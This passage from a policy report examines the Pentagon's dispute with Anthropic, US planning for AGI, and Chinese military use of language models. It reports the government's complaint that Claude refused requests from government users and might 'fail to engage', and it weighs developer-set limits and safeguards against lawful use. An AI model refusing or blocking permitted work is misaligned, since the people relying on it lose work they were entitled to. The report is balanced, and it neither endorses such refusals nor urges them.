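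In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on the wider law. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which in the majority's view "manipulates" how the product works. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but the majority read the law as applying whatever the supplier's motive. The restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage".

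Some of this evidence is weak. One refusal that the government cited repeatedly in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, which was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The fear about future models is harder to dismiss, since Anthropic could train the next Claude to refuse more requests. But the Pentagon tests each new model before using it and would face the same risk with any supplier.

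Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now accept the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Her worry seems justified, because developers train nearly every commercial chatbot to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, that training could make almost any chatbot a supply-chain risk if the Pentagon objected to it.

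Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes, but the judges also disagreed about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Katsas reasons that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon kept doing business with it. The Pentagon acted only when the company rejected a contract term, so Katsas concludes that the term must have been the cause. Lin reasoned that the restrictions had also existed for years, and that nobody had called them a security risk until the dispute became public.

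Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a public criticism and the final refusal, so the timing does not show which of them prompted the response. The breadth of the response supports Lin's view. A contract dispute explains why the Pentagon would stop using Claude, but not why Hegseth would forbid a company that supplies army boots from buying it for accounting. Katsas did not have to defend that ban, because his court was reviewing only the narrower procurement order.

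Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation will continue to bind defence contractors until a court or the Pentagon changes it.

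### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised the same concerns. The public record mostly supports this, since OpenAI and the other companies in the May 2026 agreements accepted lawful use as the standard. The full contracts are not public, so some may contain unannounced limits.

OpenAI did keep some control through its own "safety stack", and has defended its deal as safer than that of its competitor, Anthropic. Anthropic's Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

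Suppose an officer asks a model to choose targets for a drone that will fire without human approval. Under Anthropic's policy, the contract forbids the request, but the model might carry it out anyway. The officer may make the same request under a contract that allows all lawful uses and includes technical safeguards, though the safeguards might block the answer. The public doesn't know which requests OpenAI's safeguards would block on a classified network. Safeguards that blocked a lawful request would seem to fit the appeals court's definition of manipulation at least as well as a clause in a usage policy does, and OpenAI's main protection is that the Pentagon agreed to them.

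### Who should decide?

The best argument for the Pentagon is accountability, since voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Anthropic. A commander also needs to know in advance what a tool will do. "Mass surveillance" has no precise definition, and if every supplier set its own limits, a headquarters using eight products would have to learn eight policies. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but commanders would not want to wait for an answer during a missile attack.

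Anthropic's strongest argument is that "lawful" and "safe" are different standards. The maker of a jet engine sets a maximum temperature because it knows when the engine fails, and nobody sees this as an attempt to control the air force. Amodei made the same kind of argument against autonomous weapons. The surveillance limit is more political because it concerns what a government ought to do with a tool that works. To defend that limit, Anthropic has to argue that the law is out of date, and that a company need not help the government take advantage of this before legislators update it.

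Despite their rhetoric, supporters of each side accept that the other may decline to do business. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, sides with the Pentagon but grants that a company may turn down the government's business. Lin, who sided with Anthropic, wrote that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor it likes. The remaining dispute is whether the government may do more than decline to buy. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court in May that the government could simply not buy Claude. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier.

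That argument is persuasive for the Pentagon's own purchases but weaker for products in which a contractor has already embedded Claude, since the Pentagon cannot remove those by declining to sign with Anthropic. An order to contractors therefore had a purpose, though it did not require a finding that Anthropic was a threat to the nation.

### Dependence and leverage

In early March Claude was the only AI system running in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. The Pentagon kept using it in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, even though it had just called Claude's maker an unacceptable risk. Presumably it had nothing as good ready to replace Claude.

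That dependence on one company eased within months, as other suppliers signed agreements for classified work. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that by 20 November Michael was saying the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". Michael also said that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development. RedState reports the opposite, and Lin's account fits RedState's better, since Anthropic had offered to drop all but two limits. The government did not cut its ties with Anthropic completely. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment".

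The Pentagon's contract gave it little power over Anthropic. The agreement was worth at most $200 million, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times as much, when it sold shares to the public in November, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. The designation gave the Pentagon more power because it affected Anthropic's other customers. A start-up that depended on defence contractors might well have given in.

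The Pentagon could not make Anthropic accept the clause, even with serious threats. As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic kept its model out of the uses it objected to, but it could not stop the military from buying a rival's model on the terms Anthropic had refused. A limit set by one developer therefore constrains the military only if competitors set the same limit or while that developer's model is clearly better than theirs.

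## Has the US government begun to plan for AGI itself?

Since December 2025, American law has required the Pentagon to plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Congress ordered the department to form a committee of very senior officials to prepare a policy for AI systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. There is no public sign that the committee has met. Other recent American initiatives have names that suggest a national effort to build AGI, but they mostly concern scientific research, computer security or AI companies' own safety rules.

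### The advice of 2017

The Pentagon had taken expert advice on AGI almost nine years earlier. Its research and engineering office sponsored JASON's January 2017 report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*. JASON is an independent group of scientists who advise the US government, mostly on sensitive subjects.

The scientists described AI as a collection of fields, such as computer vision, language processing and robotics, which aim at specific tasks and draw on machine learning. AGI was a research area within AI, with few researchers and little funding, that aimed to build a machine that could do any task a person might do. JASON thought futurists, science fiction writers and the public paid it far more attention than its size or results justified.

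The group also thought that an AGI would have its own aims, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which summarized the study. By that standard, weapons with some "autonomy" were "not even a small step" towards AGI. A missile that steers towards the strongest radar echo follows rules, perhaps complicated ones, but cannot choose its own aims. The group warned that the Pentagon might confuse the public by calling such weapons autonomous.

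JASON advised the Pentagon to keep its AGI portfolio "modest" because the field was not advancing rapidly. It saw more promise in AI that augments people, and recommended significant support for it. It also wanted the department to fund basic research in the fastest-moving parts of AI, including deep learning, and to employ people who could follow them. Its main worry was about engineering. FAS quotes its view that nobody had worked out how to check that neural networks were reliable and hard to attack, which could obstruct their military use, especially in lethal systems.

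The few military-funded university projects in the two surveys fit this advice, but they don't show that officials followed it, because several of the grants predate it.

JASON's advice about deep learning turned out to be more relevant to AGI than its advice about AGI itself. In June 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. An official tracking progress toward AGI would have learned more from following deep learning than from following self-described AGI projects.

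### Two "Manhattan Projects"

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it, was much more ambitious. In its November 2024 annual report, it recommended that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to and acquire AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. This definition is very demanding and close to what others call superintelligence.

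The commission expected companies to do much of the work. It wanted the government to have the money and authority to sign broad, multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre firms. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before others, so a chipmaker, for example, would have to supply the AGI programme before a games company.

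This was the clearest official call for the United States to build AGI, but the commission can only advise. Congress has not publicly funded such a programme, and the law it passed a year later was about planning for AGI rather than building it.

President Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project in November 2025, when he launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. He assigned it to the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories and maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The department is to connect the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, and use it to train AI models for science and build agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The priority subjects include nuclear energy, biotechnology, critical materials, quantum computing and semiconductors.

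The order does not list AGI among its goals. Under the Genesis Mission, the department is building AI for science. The mission is still relevant to the military case for AGI, because Shulman and Armstrong expected the decisive advantage to come from faster research, and a collection of specialised scientific models might provide some of that advantage even if none of them was general. Military benefits are likely, since some of the same laboratories design nuclear weapons. But the main reason to count the mission as an AGI project would be the comparison with the Manhattan Project.

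### From an AGI committee to an "AI Futures" committee

On 31 July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee in the Pentagon. Congress put a revised version into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy. The revised version became law on 18 December 2025 as the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

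The bill and the act have the same deadlines and nearly the same members and list of technologies to watch, but Congress made several changes that shifted the emphasis away from AGI.

| | Rounds's bill, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | Systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
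| Rival countries | Their progress "towards the goal of achieving" AGI | Their use of AI, "including any pursuit" of AGI |
| Strategy | For adopting AGI | For adopting, governing and overseeing "advanced or general purpose" AI |
| Money | Resources needed, including new methods such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees | Broad needs for funding, staff and infrastructure |
| Human control | "Ethical and policy guardrails" | Guardrails to keep people making decisions, and an assessment of whether they can override the AI |
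| Meetings | No minimum | At least once every three months |

The most interesting thing Congress removed is the reference to purchase commitments. If the Pentagon promised to spend $20 billion on the first system that could do any staff officer's job, an AI company could use that promise to raise money from investors to build the system. The military would then be helping to pay for AGI before anyone had made it. The bill only required the committee to consider such methods, but the act does not mention them.

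The missing definition of AGI may matter more in practice. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used a definition from IBM when it reported on the provision in December 2025. The committee will also have to choose one. It could pick a definition that puts AGI decades away, which would let members avoid dealing with it if they wanted to, or one under which the Pentagon already uses AGI.

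The act names 13 officials as members, with the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as co-chairs. The others include the second-in-command of each armed service, the under secretaries responsible for purchasing, research, intelligence and the budget, and the head of the AI office. Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, is a member as under secretary for research. Together, the members control enough money and staff to act on their conclusions.

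The first of their six duties is to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including AGI. They must also forecast how the technology could develop over several time horizons. The forecasts must cover frontier models and agents, as well as brain-like computing and cognitive science, which military agencies were funding at universities long before ChatGPT.

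The committee must assess where America's adversaries are heading with AI and prepare defences against their use of it. It must also study how general-purpose AI would affect future commanders, for example whether a general could still keep control of a battle if software were making many of the smaller decisions. Its remaining duty is the adoption strategy, including guardrails and resource estimates.

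These duties are mainly planning, with some internal oversight. Section 1535 doesn't authorise the committee to build anything or award research grants. The wording of the first duty is also awkward, because "any existing" systems change all the time. A model more advanced than anything that existed in December 2025 may be in routine use at the Pentagon before the committee finishes its policy.

### Has the committee met?

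The Pentagon was supposed to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, found no public material by 30 June showing whether it had done so or whether the committee had met. No announcement appears to have been made since. This lack of public information is weak evidence that the Pentagon missed the deadline, because the law does not require it to tell Congress or the public about either step. The committee's thirteen senior officials could meet every quarter without announcing it.

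There are better reasons to doubt that the committee will do much. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and the law guarantees less work on AGI than six full-time officials would do in a year. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that the committee may meet only three or four times before its report is due. They think its members, who are already very busy, might hand the job to subordinates with less authority, who would produce a document that satisfies Congress but postpones the difficult questions.

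Even so, the analysis gives reasons for cautious optimism. The Pentagon has used similar committees to speed up its work on software and autonomous systems, and a report to Congress gives officials a reason to start. It also helps if particular members of Congress keep asking about it.

On 3 March 2026, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to Hegseth asking for a briefing within 60 days on the department's plans for the committee. The full letter is in Banks (2026), *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*. Most of his questions are about intelligence, such as which Chinese companies and scientists matter most, and how well the United States can predict a Chinese model's capabilities before its release.

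In one group of questions, Banks asked whether AI could become so good at AI research that it would improve very rapidly, whether this could give one country an enduring lead, and how the United States would notice if China were close to achieving it. Shulman and Armstrong had raised the same possibility in 2011, when few people outside a small research community took it seriously. The senator's letter shows that the idea had reached the people who write defence law, though it does not make the argument any stronger.

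The committee's report is due by 31 January 2027. The deputy secretary may attach a classified annex but has to publish the rest, so outsiders will then be able to judge how serious the planning is. A report that defined AGI, gave a range of dates for it and estimated what the department would need to spend would be good evidence of real work, whereas a few pages repeating the law would suggest that little had been done. The committee continues until the end of 2027, but Congress did not require anything specific from it in those last 11 months.

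Meanwhile, the Pentagon's leaders want to adopt AI quickly. In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. The head of the department had therefore taken a position, before the committee's deadline, on one of the main risks the committee was supposed to study.

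On 5 June President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that they could quickly acquire the most advanced models from several companies. The memorandum concerns the use of AI, and its deadline comes before the department's own system for checking AI is due. The 2026 defence act doesn't require a standard method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that companies release new frontier models many times a year. Several generations could be released and replaced before the first assessments are finished.

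### What the next defence act might add

Congress had not passed the defence act for fiscal 2027 by 3 December 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the act will change the committee's job. That day the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began a procedure that could combine the act with a temporary spending bill before government funding ran out on 11 December (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*).

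The published summaries of the House and Senate defence policy bills for fiscal year 2027 do not mention AGI. The House bill, which passed by 219 votes to 206 in July, includes a programme for reporting faults and security weaknesses in military AI, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate committee's version would create a system for using AI agents throughout the Pentagon and let it set up a separate command for autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. These provisions would mostly affect how the military uses AI that is already available to it.

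Other proposals did concern AGI, including two in *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list from With Honor, which supports military veterans in Congress. The first would add an assessment of China's progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power. The second would make the head of the Pentagon's AI office responsible for addressing threats from AGI.

Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina filed the most detailed plan on 16 June 2026, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The amendment would give the AI office an "AGI Preparedness Initiative". The office would define several levels of AGI, run war games about sudden advances and plan for a crisis, including how to coordinate with AI companies and the owners of large computing centres. It would also keep a classified database of Chinese military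 AI programmes and the people who run them.

Unlike section 1535, the amendment deals with expertise. At least half of the technical staff working on AGI would need a graduate degree in a relevant field or equivalent experience. They would also spend at least 90 days at a leading AI laboratory or company to keep their knowledge current. All generals and admirals would take a course that covered, among other things, how close AGI might be.

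The amendment would also require the Pentagon's AI office to consider controls for the most dangerous systems, modelled on the Energy Department's rules for nuclear secrets. The office would also have to "assess the value" of a centralised, highly secure Pentagon-led project to develop AGI. This assessment would cover who would command the project, where it would be, how many people it would need and how to keep Chinese spies out.

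That request to study building AGI is much more specific than the commission's 2024 recommendation. But members of Congress file far more amendments to the defence bill than the House votes on, and MeriTalk does not list Harrigan's initiative among the technology provisions of the bill that passed five weeks later. The amendment is good evidence that at least one lawmaker took a military AGI project seriously as an option, but it is little evidence of what the Pentagon wants.

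### Classified tests of frontier models

The government has made more visible progress on a narrower problem. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced computer security tasks. A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The NSA is a Pentagon agency that spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks.

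A company whose new model finds serious flaws in banking software, for example, can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. They can then choose those partners together, so that organizations such as banks and electricity companies have time to repair their systems before criminals get a similar tool.

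Companies do not have to take part in this oversight, and a developer could avoid the tests by not asking for them. The order expressly rules out using the process to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

The tests measure one dangerous ability, hacking, and are not designed to detect AGI. They might cover a narrow program that could only break into computers, but they would not cover a very general model that was bad at hacking. In practice, the best hacking models have been general-purpose ones. Even so, an NSA finding that a model had passed the threshold would not be an official finding that AGI had arrived.

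The NSA's role gives the military an early look at the most capable models, some before the public knows they exist. Under the "any connection" rule in Baum's survey and its successor, a company that joined the tests would count as having a military tie even if it refused to sell to the armed forces, but the tie would be very little evidence of who was directing the company's research.

A separate section of the 2026 act also requires the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). This guidance is useful whether or not AGI is near, because a stolen model can be valuable even if it falls far short of doing every human job.

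### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for oversight. The controls are meant to address dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

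The accord leaves the companies to oversee themselves. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called it "morally binding", and it seems to have no legal force. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the text says only that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time". The accord does not commit the signatories to build AGI or to supply the military. Amodei signed it for Anthropic four days after the company lost in the appeals court.

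Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a policy task force, on 4 October. "Super Intelligence" is just the administration's new term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other three members are Michael from the Pentagon and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

The Force is supposed to coordinate the government's work on AI and consult companies, consumer groups, religious organisations and others. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that Clayton has said it will examine existing law and consider what Congress could do. He compared the task with finance, where regulators and banks developed risk models together. This is planning for AI policy in general, and perhaps for later oversight. The announcement gave the group no stated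 powers and no role in enforcing the accord.

It is also unclear when the Force will finish. El Cronista found no timetable in Trump's announcement, but Crowell & Moring, relying on press reports, expects a report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. That report would be due on 1 February 2027, the day after the Pentagon committee's. Michael sits on both bodies, so the two reports may well agree, though only the committee is legally required to address AGI.

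### Is the US military building AGI?

None of these laws, orders and proposals shows the US military building AGI, and neither do its published agreements with AI companies. The recommendation of 2024 and Harrigan's amendment come closest, but the first is advice to Congress and the second is a request for a study. Harrigan sits on the House Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon, so it would be odd for him to ask whether an AGI project was worth starting if he knew one already existed. This is only modest evidence that there is no such project, because the Pentagon can limit knowledge of its most secret programmes to a handful of lawmakers.

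The strongest reason to suspect that the government is planning for AGI is a budget request. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Trump administration asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in fiscal 2027. The money could pay for data centres large enough to train a frontier model, but these could equally run models that the Pentagon buys from companies for GenAI.mil and for secret networks. The second use seems more likely, since the department has recently been replacing its own chatbots with commercial ones, and the published description of the request does not mention AGI. Both chambers' defence policy bills left out the $350 billion package that contained the request.

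Besides money and buildings, the Pentagon would need an enormous number of chips and several hundred of the world's best AI researchers. Most of those researchers work for a few companies at salaries that no government pays, so the Pentagon would have to hire them away or persuade one of the companies to do the work in secret. To find hidden Chinese AI programmes, Banks suggested tracking electricity use, cooling equipment, chip shipments and the layout of buildings. An American programme of the same size would leave similar traces, though officials could disguise some of them as part of the data centres they are already planning.

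## What is known about China and other countries?

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want general-purpose AI and have probably begun to use it. The Chinese state also pays for research that many of its scientists expect to lead to general AI. It is harder to tell whether companies such as DeepSeek help the PLA directly, because the main claims come from American officials who have published little of their evidence. Nothing in the public record shows the PLA building AGI itself.

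### Military-civil fusion

China has a policy, called military-civil fusion, of getting its armed forces to share technology with civilian companies and universities. It grew out of reforms that began in 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. President Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping later made it a central part of his defence programme. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes two main aims, which are to let the armed forces use civilian technology and to make a notoriously inefficient arms industry improve by having civilian firms compete for defence contracts. Chinese officials now use the phrase less often in public, but their goals seem to be the same.

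China's policy of military-civil fusion makes the codes from the AGI surveys hard to apply. The government encourages contacts with the PLA, so most of the country's large technology firms would probably get a "yes" under the "any connection" rule. However, the policy alone is not evidence that a particular company cooperates with the military. Coding every Chinese AI firm "yes" because of it would be like coding every American university "yes" because the Pentagon invites them all to apply for grants.

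The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies has the same problem. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's leading AI developers, to the list, which had included Tencent since January 2025. Ynet's *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties* reports that Alibaba and Baidu both rejected the claim, and that Alibaba denied being a military company or "part of any military-civil fusion strategy". Even if that is true, it would not justify a "no" for Alibaba in the surveys, because a firm can sell software to an army without being a military company.

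Business Today's *US escalates pressure on China* points out that, because of military-civil fusion, the Pentagon could list nearly any Chinese company that operates in the United States. Trade concerns can also affect which companies are listed. In February 2026 the Pentagon posted a version of the list without two Chinese memory-chip makers and withdrew it within minutes. Some officials had worried that leaving the two companies off would help them at the expense of American and South Korean competitors. John McEntee, a former White House official who lobbies for Tencent, ridiculed the Pentagon's logic by saying it would make Ford and GM American military companies. GM would in fact get a "yes" under the surveys' rule, because one of its subsidiaries builds vehicles for the US Army.

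Contracts are better evidence than the policy or the list. McFaul and colleagues work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that has produced much of the public evidence on Chinese military AI. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and looked up each of the 338 organisations that won at least two. Most of the top winners were state-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing defence ties. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, and most of those were founded after 2010.

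Civilian firms supply the PLA with AI, but the sums are small. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, and the "AI-related" category ranged from language models to virtual reality and logistics systems. McFaul and colleagues warn that Chinese companies often have opaque ownership, and that many of the firms they counted as non-state almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The notices are therefore good evidence of who sells to the PLA, but they don't reliably show how independent those sellers are.

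### State money for general AI

The clearest evidence on AGI research in China concerns civilian funding. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, another CSET study, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) used public sources to identify who in China was taking which steps towards general AI. They had found almost no systematic work on the subject by American or European researchers, and especially little that used Chinese-language sources.

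Hannas and colleagues deliberately avoided the term "AGI". The usual Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, puts "general" before "artificial intelligence". After examining hundreds of Chinese documents, they concluded that it normally means more broadly capable AI, which might be less able than a human, about as able, or more so. A Chinese laboratory that announces work on "general AI" may therefore have a more modest goal than the one in OpenAI's charter.

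Hannas and colleagues looked at three fields: ordinary machine learning, brain-inspired AI, and devices that connect brains to computers. They described about 30 organisations, chosen for their standing, published research and stated goals. Several were companies. A national laboratory led by Baidu announced in 2017 that it would "build a research platform for general AI". In 2021 Alibaba's research academy unveiled a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and said it hoped to make this the world's leading AGI model. The researchers did not claim that their list was complete, and said they might have missed something important in a provincial laboratory.

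Brain-inspired AI is more distinctively Chinese, at least in how much official support it gets. Researchers in this field try to describe mathematically what biological neurons do and run those descriptions on a computer, hoping to match abilities that come easily to people, such as continual learning and planning. In *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, Hannas and Chang (2021) examined 561 Chinese papers and found that 352 were about brain-inspired AI, brain mapping or brain-computer interfaces. They also identified 30 institutes that mainly did research in one of these areas.

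Chinese funding for brain-inspired AI research comes from several parts of the state. In 2018 the National Natural Science Foundation, the main source of state grants for individual researchers, listed nine funding categories for AI based on cognitive science and neuroscience. The science ministry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and several cities also offered grants. A Shanghai centre run by Mu-ming Poo, who leads the China Brain Project, hosts a "brain intelligence" park that opened in 2018 with a budget of $1.5 billion for brain-inspired AI research. The 2020 survey of AGI projects put the China Brain Project in its smallest size band. The park and the project are different, but the contrast suggests that people who search mainly in English can badly underestimate the scale of Chinese research.

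In a survey that Hannas and Chang cite, 74% of Chinese AI scientists said that brain-inspired AI would lead to general AI, as did 83% of the specialists in it. People who have built careers on an approach tend to be optimistic about it, so the figures are better evidence of the researchers' aims than of their chances of success. Other prominent Chinese scientists were less confident about their country's position. Zheng Nanning, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, thought China would need another five to ten years to catch up in basic theory and algorithms.

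Hannas and Chang go further and connect this research with a 2017 national plan in which the State Council, China's cabinet, sought a "first-mover advantage" in AI. They take the phrase to suggest a country whose AI keeps improving itself, so that its early lead grows until nobody else can compete. The phrase is weak evidence for that reading, because business schools have taught it for decades.

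The two studies show that the Chinese state funds research that many people would count as work on AGI, but not that the PLA pays for it or sets its goals. Hannas and colleagues left the military question to other publications and said only that Chinese planners knew about AI's role in war. Military-civil fusion gives the PLA a way to obtain the results, but the Pentagon arguably has a way to obtain the results of American university research too.

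### What the PLA asks companies to supply

In *China’s Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 of the PLA's AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 to learn what the PLA itself wants. They selected the requests with keywords and a language model, translated them with a language model, and then read a large subset themselves, checking the translations against the Chinese text. They focused on command, surveillance, communications, cybersecurity and targeting, and left most robots and vehicles for later studies.

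The requests are varied. One unit wanted a system that could use news and other sources to predict how certain kinds of events would develop. Another wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. At least one request was clearly for general-purpose AI, namely "large foundation models" that could work together on video, images, speech, text and code. Probasco and colleagues think that software to help commanders make decisions especially appeals to the PLA, because its leaders see weaknesses in their officer corps and hope that AI can compensate for them.

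Most of the notices offered small budgets and allowed three to six months for the work, which is too little money and time to train a frontier model. The units were evidently looking for experiments, prototypes and adaptations of existing technology, much as the Pentagon was when it signed its first agreements with American AI companies. The study does not show how much of the PLA's interest is in general models, because the researchers decided that counting notices by technique would be misleading.

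Notices that name a model provide more specific evidence. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) reports requests for the PLA to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, and concludes that the Chinese military is "actively adopting" commercial language models. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models.

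Cheung and Lau found only dozens of notices on a platform that publishes about 25,000 a day, or roughly 4.5 million in six months, although most of those presumably have nothing to do with software. Reuters checked some of the evidence independently. In an article carried by BusinessWorld, it reported that a dozen PLA tenders indicated the use of DeepSeek, but said it could not verify every tender in the Jamestown study.

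The winning bidders were mostly private companies other than DeepSeek. One of the largest contracts went to 100 Trust, a firm in Shanxi province that sells computers built around Huawei chips. DeepSeek publishes its models for download, so a contractor can install one on a military server without paying or telling DeepSeek. These notices are therefore good evidence that the PLA wants to use a general model, and reasonable evidence that it does, but they do not show that the model's developer helped.

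### Papers by military researchers

Chinese military researchers also write about language models in academic journals. In June 2024, six researchers described ChatBIT, a military question-answering system that they had built on Llama 2, Meta's freely available model. They wanted it to gather and process intelligence and help commanders make operational decisions. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Japan Times (2024).

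The researchers claimed that ChatBIT performed about 90% as well as OpenAI's GPT-4. But Tom's Hardware notes that they did not explain how they had tested it or say whether anyone had used it in the field. The version of Llama they chose had 13 billion parameters, which was small even then. ChatBIT shows that military researchers adapted a general model, but not that the PLA relies on one, much less that Meta cooperated. Meta's terms at the time prohibited military use, though the company had no practical way to enforce them on people who had already downloaded the model.

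Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* attributes Llama's appeal to its flexibility and efficiency. DeepSeek's models later gave Chinese researchers a domestic alternative with the same advantages, and papers from the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA institution, recommend them for drones and electronic warfare. One of the papers that Cheung and Lau cite gives DeepSeek's size as about an eighth of GPT-4's. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, so readers cannot check this figure, and the enthusiasm in such papers deserves some caution.

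Other PLA authors have doubts. Experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy wrote that DeepSeek's R1 model was far too large for small drones, while the more suitable V3 reasoned less well and sometimes recommended overly aggressive target choices. Some worried about leaks and tampering, because parts of the software are open to everyone. These objections make the evidence more convincing, since officers would have little reason to argue about the faults of a system nobody was considering.

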